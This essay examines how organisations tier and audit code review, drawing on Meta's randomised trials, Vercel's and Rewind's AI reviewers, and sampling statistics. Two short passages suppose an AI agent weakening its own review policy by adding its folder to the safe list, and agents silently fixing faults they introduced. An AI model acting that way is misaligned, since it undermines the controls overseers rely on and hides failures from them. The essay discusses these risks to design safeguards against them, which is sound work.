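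The decision rule p × L × c > R shows when a board could pay for itself. A 15-minute discussion among eight people costs $240 at the earlier rate. If a change has a 0.1% chance of a fault that would cost $10 million, the board needs to catch only 2.4% of such faults to break even. For an ordinary feature with a 1% chance of a $5,000 loss, the board would lose money even if it caught every fault. Delay adds to the cost in both cases. This supports sending a handful of changes a year to a board rather than 57 a week.

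DORA doesn't seem to have tested the question again. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, is mainly about AI. It associates AI use with faster but less stable delivery, and the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that the link with instability had persisted from the year before. The report describes one of its seven types of team as "constrained by process", but it doesn't test approval boards. RedMonk also points out that in 2025 DORA dropped its low, medium, high and elite groups, so nobody can directly update the 2.6 figure.

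DORA's 2026 edition is about the return on investment from AI. Kodus' *DORA 2026*, a vendor's commentary on it, argues that AI can move the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. DORA's guidance on approvals still cites the 2019 results.

### Meta's trial of an extra reviewer

Meta has run a controlled experiment on code review, although DORA had earlier justified its reliance on surveys by arguing that companies "won't sacrifice profits to fit into control groups". Over five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 diffs to two groups. All the diffs were in the riskiest 5% by Meta's Diff Risk Score, the trained model described earlier.

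The 7,981 diffs in the control group went through the usual review. For the other 7,813, Meta added three steps:

1. Software assigned an extra reviewer, chosen mainly for recent work on the same files and with the same author.
2. The author could clear the warning with approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. A plan for safe rollback, such as putting the new code behind a feature flag, also cleared it.
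3. An author who tried to land the diff without doing either saw a dialog box, but could continue by giving a reason, such as an urgent fix.

| Outcome | Relative change compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Diffs that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Long comments from reviewers | +9% |
| Versions of each diff | +4.89% |
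| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
| Time from submission to landing | +0.45% |
| Rejections by reviewers | No significant change |

These are relative increases, so the absolute changes are smaller than they may look. Paraspatki and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, but their p-value for abandonment suggests that authors in the control group abandoned roughly 9% of their diffs. The extra steps would then have raised the rate to about 10.2%, or one more abandoned diff in every 85.

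The 0.45% delay would add less than three minutes to a diff that normally takes ten hours to land. Heavier review doesn't have to mean waiting weeks for a board.

### Lower scores or safer code?

Because assignment was random, we can conclude that the extra steps caused these differences, whereas none of the surveys can show cause. We can't tell from this whether the code became safer, because the risk score is a model's estimate, and Paraspatki and colleagues caution that a lower score may not mean fewer incidents.

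The distinction matters because diff authors had a reason to lower the score. Paraspatki and colleagues explain that a score below the threshold unblocked the diff without the extra approval. An author could lower the score by removing a dangerous edit or by making the diff look safer, for example with a longer test plan, which is also an input to the model.

Abandonment is just as hard to interpret. Paraspatki and colleagues take it as a sign of caution, and some authors probably did drop bad ideas. Others may have split the work into smaller diffs with lower scores and resubmitted it, in which case the original diff would count as abandoned even if every line eventually landed.

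The increase in reading time is puzzlingly small. If reviewers normally spent half an hour on a risky diff, a 0.97% increase would be about 17 seconds, far less than a second person would need to read it properly. Perhaps the extra reviewer often replaced someone who would have read the diff anyway. Much of the effect may also have come from the warning and the dialog box. The trial tested all the measures together, so we can't separate the effect of another reader from the effect of making the author stop and think.

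Paraspatki and colleagues don't report incidents for either group in the trial, though they plan to study longer-term outcomes. Meta could probably find out whether incidents fell. In its 2023 test of the risk score, the riskiest 5% of changes had an incident rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, detecting a 50% drop would take about 5,300 diffs in each group, fewer than the trial had. Detecting a 25% drop would take about 25,000 in each group, or roughly 16 weeks at the trial's pace.

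Even a small reduction in incidents would justify the extra steps. If they cost $10 a diff and an incident costs $50,000, they pay for themselves by preventing one incident in 44. So it was reasonable for Meta to adopt them before it had proof that they worked.

However, the trial excluded configuration diffs, so it provides no evidence about the kind of change that caused several of the large outages described earlier. Reviewers probably couldn't have caught those changes, but a slower rollout might have contained the damage.

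### Choosing a better reviewer

Engineers complained that the extra reviewers often didn't know the relevant code. Meta's older recommendation system was designed to find quick responders, so Paraspatki and colleagues built a new one for risky diffs. They trained it to favour people who had spent time on the author's work, knew the files and had commented on related changes.

A second randomised trial compared the two systems on 5,372 diffs from the riskiest 2.5%. Reviewers chosen by the new system made 9.94% more comments, accepted 7.77% more diffs and spent 10.79% more time reading. Better-matched reviewers were therefore more involved, which is worthwhile if they notice more. But the trial found no significant difference in the outcomes Meta used to measure safety, which were how many diffs ended below the risk threshold and how many diffs were abandoned by their authors. It had only a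 third as many diffs as the first trial and lasted two weeks, so it could have missed a small effect.

### High-risk changes at Vercel

Vercel's experience shows that extra attention can lead reviewers to raise more security concerns, but that labeling a change high-risk guarantees little. Once safe changes no longer needed a reviewer, people got to large high-risk ones sooner and raised security concerns far more often, in about 71 of 261 high-risk changes. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but Vercel doesn't report how many of the concerns were justified.

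Reviewers still approved about 31 of the 261 changes almost automatically, nearly the same share as before. Reviewers who barely read changes don't seem to have altered their habits when they had fewer to read.

Vercel also describes one rollback during the experiment, made after a change to redirects caused an incident. Redirects are the rules that send visitors from one web address to another. The classifier had rated the change HIGH, and a person had reviewed, approved and merged it.

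Vercel reasonably presents this as a success for the classifier, but the label and the required human review still failed to stop the fault. This is only one case, and the fault may have been nearly impossible to see in the code. If so, a second reviewer might have missed it too. Turning on the new redirects for a few visitors first would probably have limited the harm.

### What a top tier can require besides another reader

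Adding a reviewer can only raise the chance of catching a fault. A team can often gain more by choosing a different kind of reviewer or by limiting the damage if everyone misses the fault.

Two reviewers with the same background tend to miss the same things. Participants in the FCA's workshops recommended specialists who could check a change from both the technical and the business side. For the shop's refund code, these might be an engineer who owns the code and someone from finance who knows which refunds the law requires. Vercel also requires designated reviewers for security-sensitive paths. The shop should name at least two people for each area so that changes don't have to wait when one of them is ill.

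When a form asks for a **rollback plan**, most authors will write "revert the change", which is often not enough. Suppose the shop releases the earlier account lock and it wrongly locks thousands of customers out. Reverting the code stops new locks, but the existing ones are in the database, so those customers still can't log in. A proper plan includes a script to unlock them, which someone has already run on test accounts. Participants in the FCA's workshops stressed that rollback plans should be thoroughly tested and cover what to tell customers.

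Some actions, such as deleting data or sending an email, can't be undone, but whoever writes the change can often delay them. If a migration would remove a column from a database table, the team could first stop using the column, wait a month and then delete it in a separate change.

The team can merge the code behind a **feature flag** that is switched off, turn the flag on for 1% of customers, and wait long enough for faults to appear. Someone has to check the change again when the flag goes on, for the reasons given earlier. A flag helps less when even one failure would be serious, such as a leak of card numbers.

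The table compares these options for the authentication change in the first worked example, which has an expected loss of $1,600 after one review. The options' effects are assumptions, and their savings can't be added together because the options overlap.

| Extra requirement | Assumed effect | Expected saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second reviewer with the same background | Catches 20% of the remaining faults | $320 |
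| Specialist in login security | Catches 50% of the remaining faults | $800 |
| Tested rollback | Halves the loss | $800 |
| Flag, on for 1% of customers first | 90% of faults appear at that stage | About $1,430 |

Any of these would be worth an hour of someone's time at $120. A second general reviewer is the least valuable of them, but most policies require one first.

Meta let authors choose between an extra approval and a plan for safe rollback. That is sensible for faults that show up quickly and do limited harm. For login and payment code, the shop should require both, because a rollback can't recover stolen data. Its rules for tier 4 could become:

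```
every change                    one owner of the code and one specialist
effects that can be undone      rollback tested before the release
effects that can't be undone    moved to a separate, later change where possible
new behaviour                   merged switched off, then 1% of customers first
work that affects other teams   entry in a shared calendar, no extra approval
```

The shop already requires two reviewers in this tier, so the new rules add no reading time. The main extra work is testing the rollback, which might take an hour for a typical change and much longer for one that alters the database.

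## How can an organisation find the changes it wrongly called low risk?

If the policy puts a dangerous change in tier 1 or 2, the change misses the extra safeguards in tier 4. The most reliable way to find such changes is to read a random sample of those merged without anyone reading them. Waiting for incidents takes less work, but it reveals only faults that do visible harm, sometimes months later. Even with sampling, few teams could read enough changes to prove that harmful faults are as rare as they hope.

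### Why false lows stay hidden

When a risky change skips review, no reviewer can notice the mistake, so the team has to rely on records of reverts and incidents. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that these records are incomplete. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and some reverts are only precautions. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident.

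Follow-up fixes reveal some faulty changes that were never reverted. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 agent-written pull requests for 30 days after they were merged into popular open-source projects. They looked for later bug fixes to the same files and used a language model to judge whether each one repaired something the original change had introduced. Human checks suggested that the model was right about 90% of the fixes it counted. By this measure, 4.5% of the merged changes needed a fix. In the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39), although the agents date from before August 2025.

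The agent that wrote the faulty change also opened the fix in 69.6% of cases. If a team lets agents merge without review, an agent could introduce a fault and repair it without anyone learning that the policy had let the fault through.

Some faults are never fixed. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used an automated code checker to compare Python projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were "code smells", signs of poor structure that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. A team could run such a checker on every unread change, though it wouldn't show which changes are dangerous to the business.

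Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, but the worst faults can take much longer to appear. Microsoft's faulty July fix led to its November 2026 outage, but it did no visible harm for over three months, until extra traffic from Teams reached the servers while some were offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that load tests missed the fault because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores. Nothing suggests that Microsoft had classed the fix as low risk, but a team that judged its policy by the first 30 days would have counted it as safe.

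### How a policy goes out of date

A policy that sorts changes well when a team writes it will get worse as the code changes. New folders appear that no pattern covers, and old folders move. A weekly job can list the folders that match no pattern and the patterns that match no file. If a pattern for payment code stops matching any files, the payment code has usually moved somewhere less protected.

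A component can also become more important without moving. If the shop recounts each component's dependents every night and raises tiers automatically, it will catch new imports within a day, but it will miss dependencies that don't involve an import, such as the refund program's reliance on the log.

Commits that arrive after a review are a more immediate problem. When an engineer at Rewind pushes a fix, the AI reviewer by default checks only whether its earlier findings are resolved, according to North. This costs about a tenth as much as a full review and avoids repeated rounds of new comments. But if the fix introduces a fault, the AI may never look for it. An engineer can request a full review, but has little reason to without suspecting a problem. The shop's policy already requires a new assessment after every commit. The shop should also cancel the earlier approval until that assessment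 is complete, because even a $1 AI review costs little compared with a change wrongly called low risk.

Teams also loosen their own thresholds. After Meta raised its limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, Adams and colleagues concluded that a team can start strictly and relax as its confidence grows. That confidence needs better evidence than a few months without an incident. Suppose a team merges 200 unread changes a week and 0.05% of them cause an incident. It would average 1.3 incidents a quarter, but 27% of quarters would have none by chance. If the team loosens the policy after every quarter without an incident and tightens it only after a disaster, the policy will drift towards too little review.

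Changes that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together, like the two that let anyone cancel another customer's order. An auditor who reads only one of them will call it safe, so the auditor should also see other recent changes to the same component.

Finally, someone can change the policy itself. An agent whose work keeps getting stuck in review might add its folder to the safe list. Rewind's policy file has designated owners who must approve any edit, and its fixed rules require a human for any change that affects who can approve future changes. The AI reviewer can't edit its own instructions or policy. These are good rules, but they depend on someone carefully reading what may be a one-line edit.

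### Auditing a random sample

An audit for the shop could work like this:

1. Every Monday, a program picks 20 changes at random from those that merged unread the week before. Authors don't know in advance which ones it will pick.
2. Each change goes to someone who knows the code. The auditor doesn't see the AI reviewer's reasons for approving it.
3. The auditor answers two questions. Does the change contain a harmful fault? Should a person have read it before it merged?
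4. If either answer is yes, the team corrects the rule responsible and checks other changes that the same rule let through.

The second question matters because misclassified changes are much more common than harmful faults. If 2% of the unread changes belong in a higher tier, auditing 20 changes a week will find about five of them in a quarter, even if none has caused damage yet.

Proving that harmful faults are rare takes far longer. The earlier 3/n rule shows how long, and it comes from a short calculation. If each change has a probability p of containing one, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

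(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

A team therefore needs 3,000 audits that find no faults to claim a rate under 0.1%. If it finds one fault, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and it needs roughly 4,700 audits to make the same claim.

Suppose a team merges 400 changes a week, and half of them skip review. At ten minutes per audit and $120 an hour, the options are:

| Audits a week | Weekly cost | Highest plausible fault rate after a clean quarter | Time to reach 3,000 audits |
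| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $400 | 1.2% | 150 weeks |
| 50 | $1,000 | 0.46% | 60 weeks |
| 200 (all of them) | $4,000 | 0.12% | 15 weeks |

At 20 audits a week, the team would need almost three years. Its code, agents and policy would all change in that time, so the early audits would provide little evidence about the current policy. The option in the last row is quicker, but the team would be back to reading every change, after the merge instead of before it.

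These figures hold only if auditors notice every fault. If they catch only a share c, the bound becomes 3/(c × n), so auditors who catch half of the faults need 6,000 clean audits to claim a rate under 0.1%. Most teams cannot support that claim, but they can realistically rule out rates above 1% or 2% and use the audits to find bad rules.

### Reading suspicious changes more often

An audit finds more faults if it concentrates on changes that look suspicious, such as those just below a risk threshold, edits to files with many dependents, or changes that received new commits after the AI reviewed them.

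Suppose 20 of the 200 unread changes look suspicious, and 2% of those contain a harmful fault, compared with 0.1% of the other 180. The overall rate is then 0.29%. With 20 audits a week, the team could choose them in three ways:

| Audits each week | Faults found, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 20 at random | One every 17 weeks |
| 15 suspicious, 5 others | One every 3 weeks |
| 10 at random, 10 suspicious | One every 4 weeks |

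The second option finds about five times as many faults as the first, but the results no longer represent all the unread changes. The auditors would find faults in about 1.5% of what they read, five times the true rate. To correct for this, the team has to count each fault in proportion to how unlikely the audit was to include it:

estimated faults = sum of (1 ÷ chance of being audited) over the faults found

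A suspicious change has a 15 in 20 chance of an audit, so each fault found in one counts as 1.33 faults. An ordinary change has a 5 in 180 chance, so each fault found in one counts as 36. If a quarter's audits found four faults in suspicious changes and none in ordinary ones, the estimate would be 5.3 faults in 2,600 changes, or 0.2%.

That estimate is less precise than it looks, because the team read only 65 ordinary changes that quarter. The true fault rate among ordinary changes could be as high as 4.6% (3/65), and a single fault in the 65 would have raised the overall estimate from 0.2% to 1.6%. Reading mostly suspicious changes helps the team find faults but makes it harder to show that the policy is safe.

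The third option is probably the best compromise. It still finds about four times as many faults as a purely random sample, and its ten random audits give a simple, unweighted estimate for all unread changes. These audits also cover faults that nobody thought to suspect.

The random half matters because suspicion may be a poor guide to which changes were wrongly called low risk. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' changes that later needed a fix with those that didn't, and found almost no difference in four signals visible at the merge. The number of commits was more useful within a single repository, where a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A team could add the number of commits to its warning signs, but the 2% and 0.1% in the example may be too optimistic.

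### What Vercel's stop rules would catch

Vercel introduced its classifier in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every pull request without affecting anything, and the team spent about three weeks improving its instructions. In the second, the classifier posted its label and reasons on each pull request so that engineers could object. In the third, changes it labelled low risk no longer needed human approval.

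Before starting, Vercel decided that it would end the experiment if any of three things happened:

- The revert rate exceeded three times the 1.7% baseline, or 5.1%.
- Rollbacks exceeded three times their baseline, or 7.2 a week.
- The team's opinion of the system turned negative.

Choosing the rules in advance was wise, because a team that already enjoys faster merges will find reasons to excuse bad results. But the limits were loose. Vercel doesn't specify whether the revert limit applied to all changes or only to unreviewed ones. If it applied only to unreviewed ones, developers would have had to revert about 12 a week to reach it, which is 13 times the rate for low-risk changes that people reviewed. If it applied to all changes, it would have allowed about 20 reverts a week, compared with the normal seven.

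The rollback rule would respond slowly to a moderate problem. If the true average doubled from 2.4 to 4.8 rollbacks a week, each week would have only an 11% chance of exceeding the limit, so the rule would take about nine weeks on average to stop the experiment. But it would almost never stop a healthy experiment. The three-times limits are therefore useful for stopping the experiment in an emergency, but not for deciding whether the policy is good. Vercel also set a stricter limit of 1% on the plausible revert rate for unreviewed changes, which is better suited to that decision.

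### What Rewind's monitoring would catch

Rewind ran the AI in shadow mode for a week and required it to agree with human reviewers at least 90% of the time before ending the trial. Such a trial can reveal a badly written rule within days, but a week is too short to reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand changes. North also describes a simulation on roughly 3,000 past pull requests, which is an easy way to get a larger sample. The simulation can show where the AI disagrees with past reviewers, but not which faults both missed.

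When someone at Rewind declares an incident or writes a report that names a pull request, the system checks whether the AI approved it and retrieves the original reasoning. Every team that lets software approve changes should copy this, because it works even if the fault surfaces a year later. Someone still has to identify the right pull request, and the check can't reveal a fault that never causes an incident.

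A warning that engineers have switched off comes back after 90 days unless someone justifies the exception again. At Rewind's rate of about 40 merges a day, the AI could approve roughly 1,000 changes in that time without the warning. That hardly matters if the warning is about untidy code, but 90 days would be far too long for a warning about leaks between customers' accounts.

Each quarter, Rewind reviews its revert rates, incidents and overrides, and someone reads a sample of the AI's comments. Sampling approved changes instead would be more useful, because the AI leaves no comment about a fault it misses.

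The table gives a rough judgement of which control would catch each kind of failure first. It includes controls at Vercel and Rewind, and some that the shop could use.

| Failure | Control most likely to catch it | Likely delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folder missing from the path list | Weekly list of unmatched folders | Up to a week |
| Component gains an important dependent | Nightly count of dependents, if the link is an import | A day; otherwise perhaps months |
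| Risky commit after approval | Cancelling the approval and assessing again | None |
| Threshold loosened slightly too far | Random audit | Several months |
| Threshold loosened much too far | Vercel's stop rules | Days or weeks |
| Two harmless changes combine | Audit by component, or a link from an incident | Weeks, or until the harm occurs |
| Agent weakens the policy file | Required approval from the file's owners | None, if they read it |
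| Useful warning switched off | Rewind's 90-day expiry | Up to 90 days |
| New AI model misses old kinds of fault | Test on past faulty changes before switching | None |

### A harmful change that passed AI review

No company seems to have published a detailed account of a harmful change that only an AI had approved. Such changes probably exist. Meta reports a very low but nonzero incident rate for the changes that RADAR reviewed. Adams and colleagues don't describe any of the incidents.

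Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the closest published case. On March 26, 2026, the company changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The agent was supposed to do this once, when the user returned, but a bug made it keep deleting its reasoning at every later step. As a result, it lost the record of why it had made earlier choices and began to repeat itself.

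The change passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after release. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Two other changes also made Claude Code worse around the same time, so users' complaints suggested a general decline rather than a specific fault.

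Human and AI reviewers both missed the bug, which shows that adding reviewers and tests may not help if they all look at the same limited part of the system. It isn't evidence that AI review is worse than human review. Anthropic later gave the faulty pull requests to its AI reviewer again, this time with the other repositories it needed to understand them. The newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. The test covered only one bug and was easier than real use because the investigators already knew which changes to check. But any team can repeat the method by keeping its past faulty changes and testing each new model on them.

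### Targets and fading attention

A team that finds false lows has to review more changes, which looks like failure if managers judge the team by the share of changes that merge unreviewed. Suppose the earlier team raises that share from 50% to 60%. Another 40 changes a week skip a half-hour review, which saves $2,400 a week. If 0.5% of them contain a fault that costs $50,000, and a reviewer would have caught half of those faults, the team loses an expected $5,000 a week. The dashboard shows the saving immediately, but the first of those faults might not do any damage for months.

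Intercom mentions a goal of having AI approve more than 50% of pull requests. It anticipates the objection that it is optimising for the number, and answers that without automation, overloaded engineers would approve changes without reading them. That is a good reason to automate some approvals, but it doesn't justify choosing 50%. Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Downtime is a much better measure, although people still approved most of those changes.

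Targets can change how people review even when nobody cheats. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for merged pull requests per engineer. The additional pull requests were larger, so engineers weren't reaching the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But human comments became rarer, and within months automated review covered more changes than human review did. The number of merged pull requests reflected the gain in speed but not the loss of human review. A team with a target for unreviewed changes should therefore report its audit results alongside its progress towards the target, and someone whose performance doesn't depend on the target should run the audits.

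Auditors' attention will also fade if they rarely find anything. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for people's tendency to stop checking a machine closely because it is usually right. This may explain some of the silent approvals that He and colleagues observed, but each reviewer's load had doubled, so their study can't separate trust in AI from lack of time. Reviewers at Vercel barely changed their habits when they had less to read, so lack of time probably isn't the whole explanation, though neither company measured attention directly.

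The problem could be worse for audits than for ordinary review. If one unread change in 1,000 contains a harmful fault, an auditor who reads 20 a week will come across such a fault about once a year. After months of clean changes, the auditor might naturally start skimming.

The shop could test its auditors by mixing known faulty changes into their audits, such as old ones that caused incidents, using a copy of the code that can't reach customers. If auditors find 12 of 20 planted faults, their catch rate is about 60%, though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At 60%, the shop would need 5,000 clean audits, not 3,000, to claim a fault rate under 0.1%. Planting 20 faults a quarter would also give auditors about three faults to find every two weeks, and so a reason to keep reading carefully.
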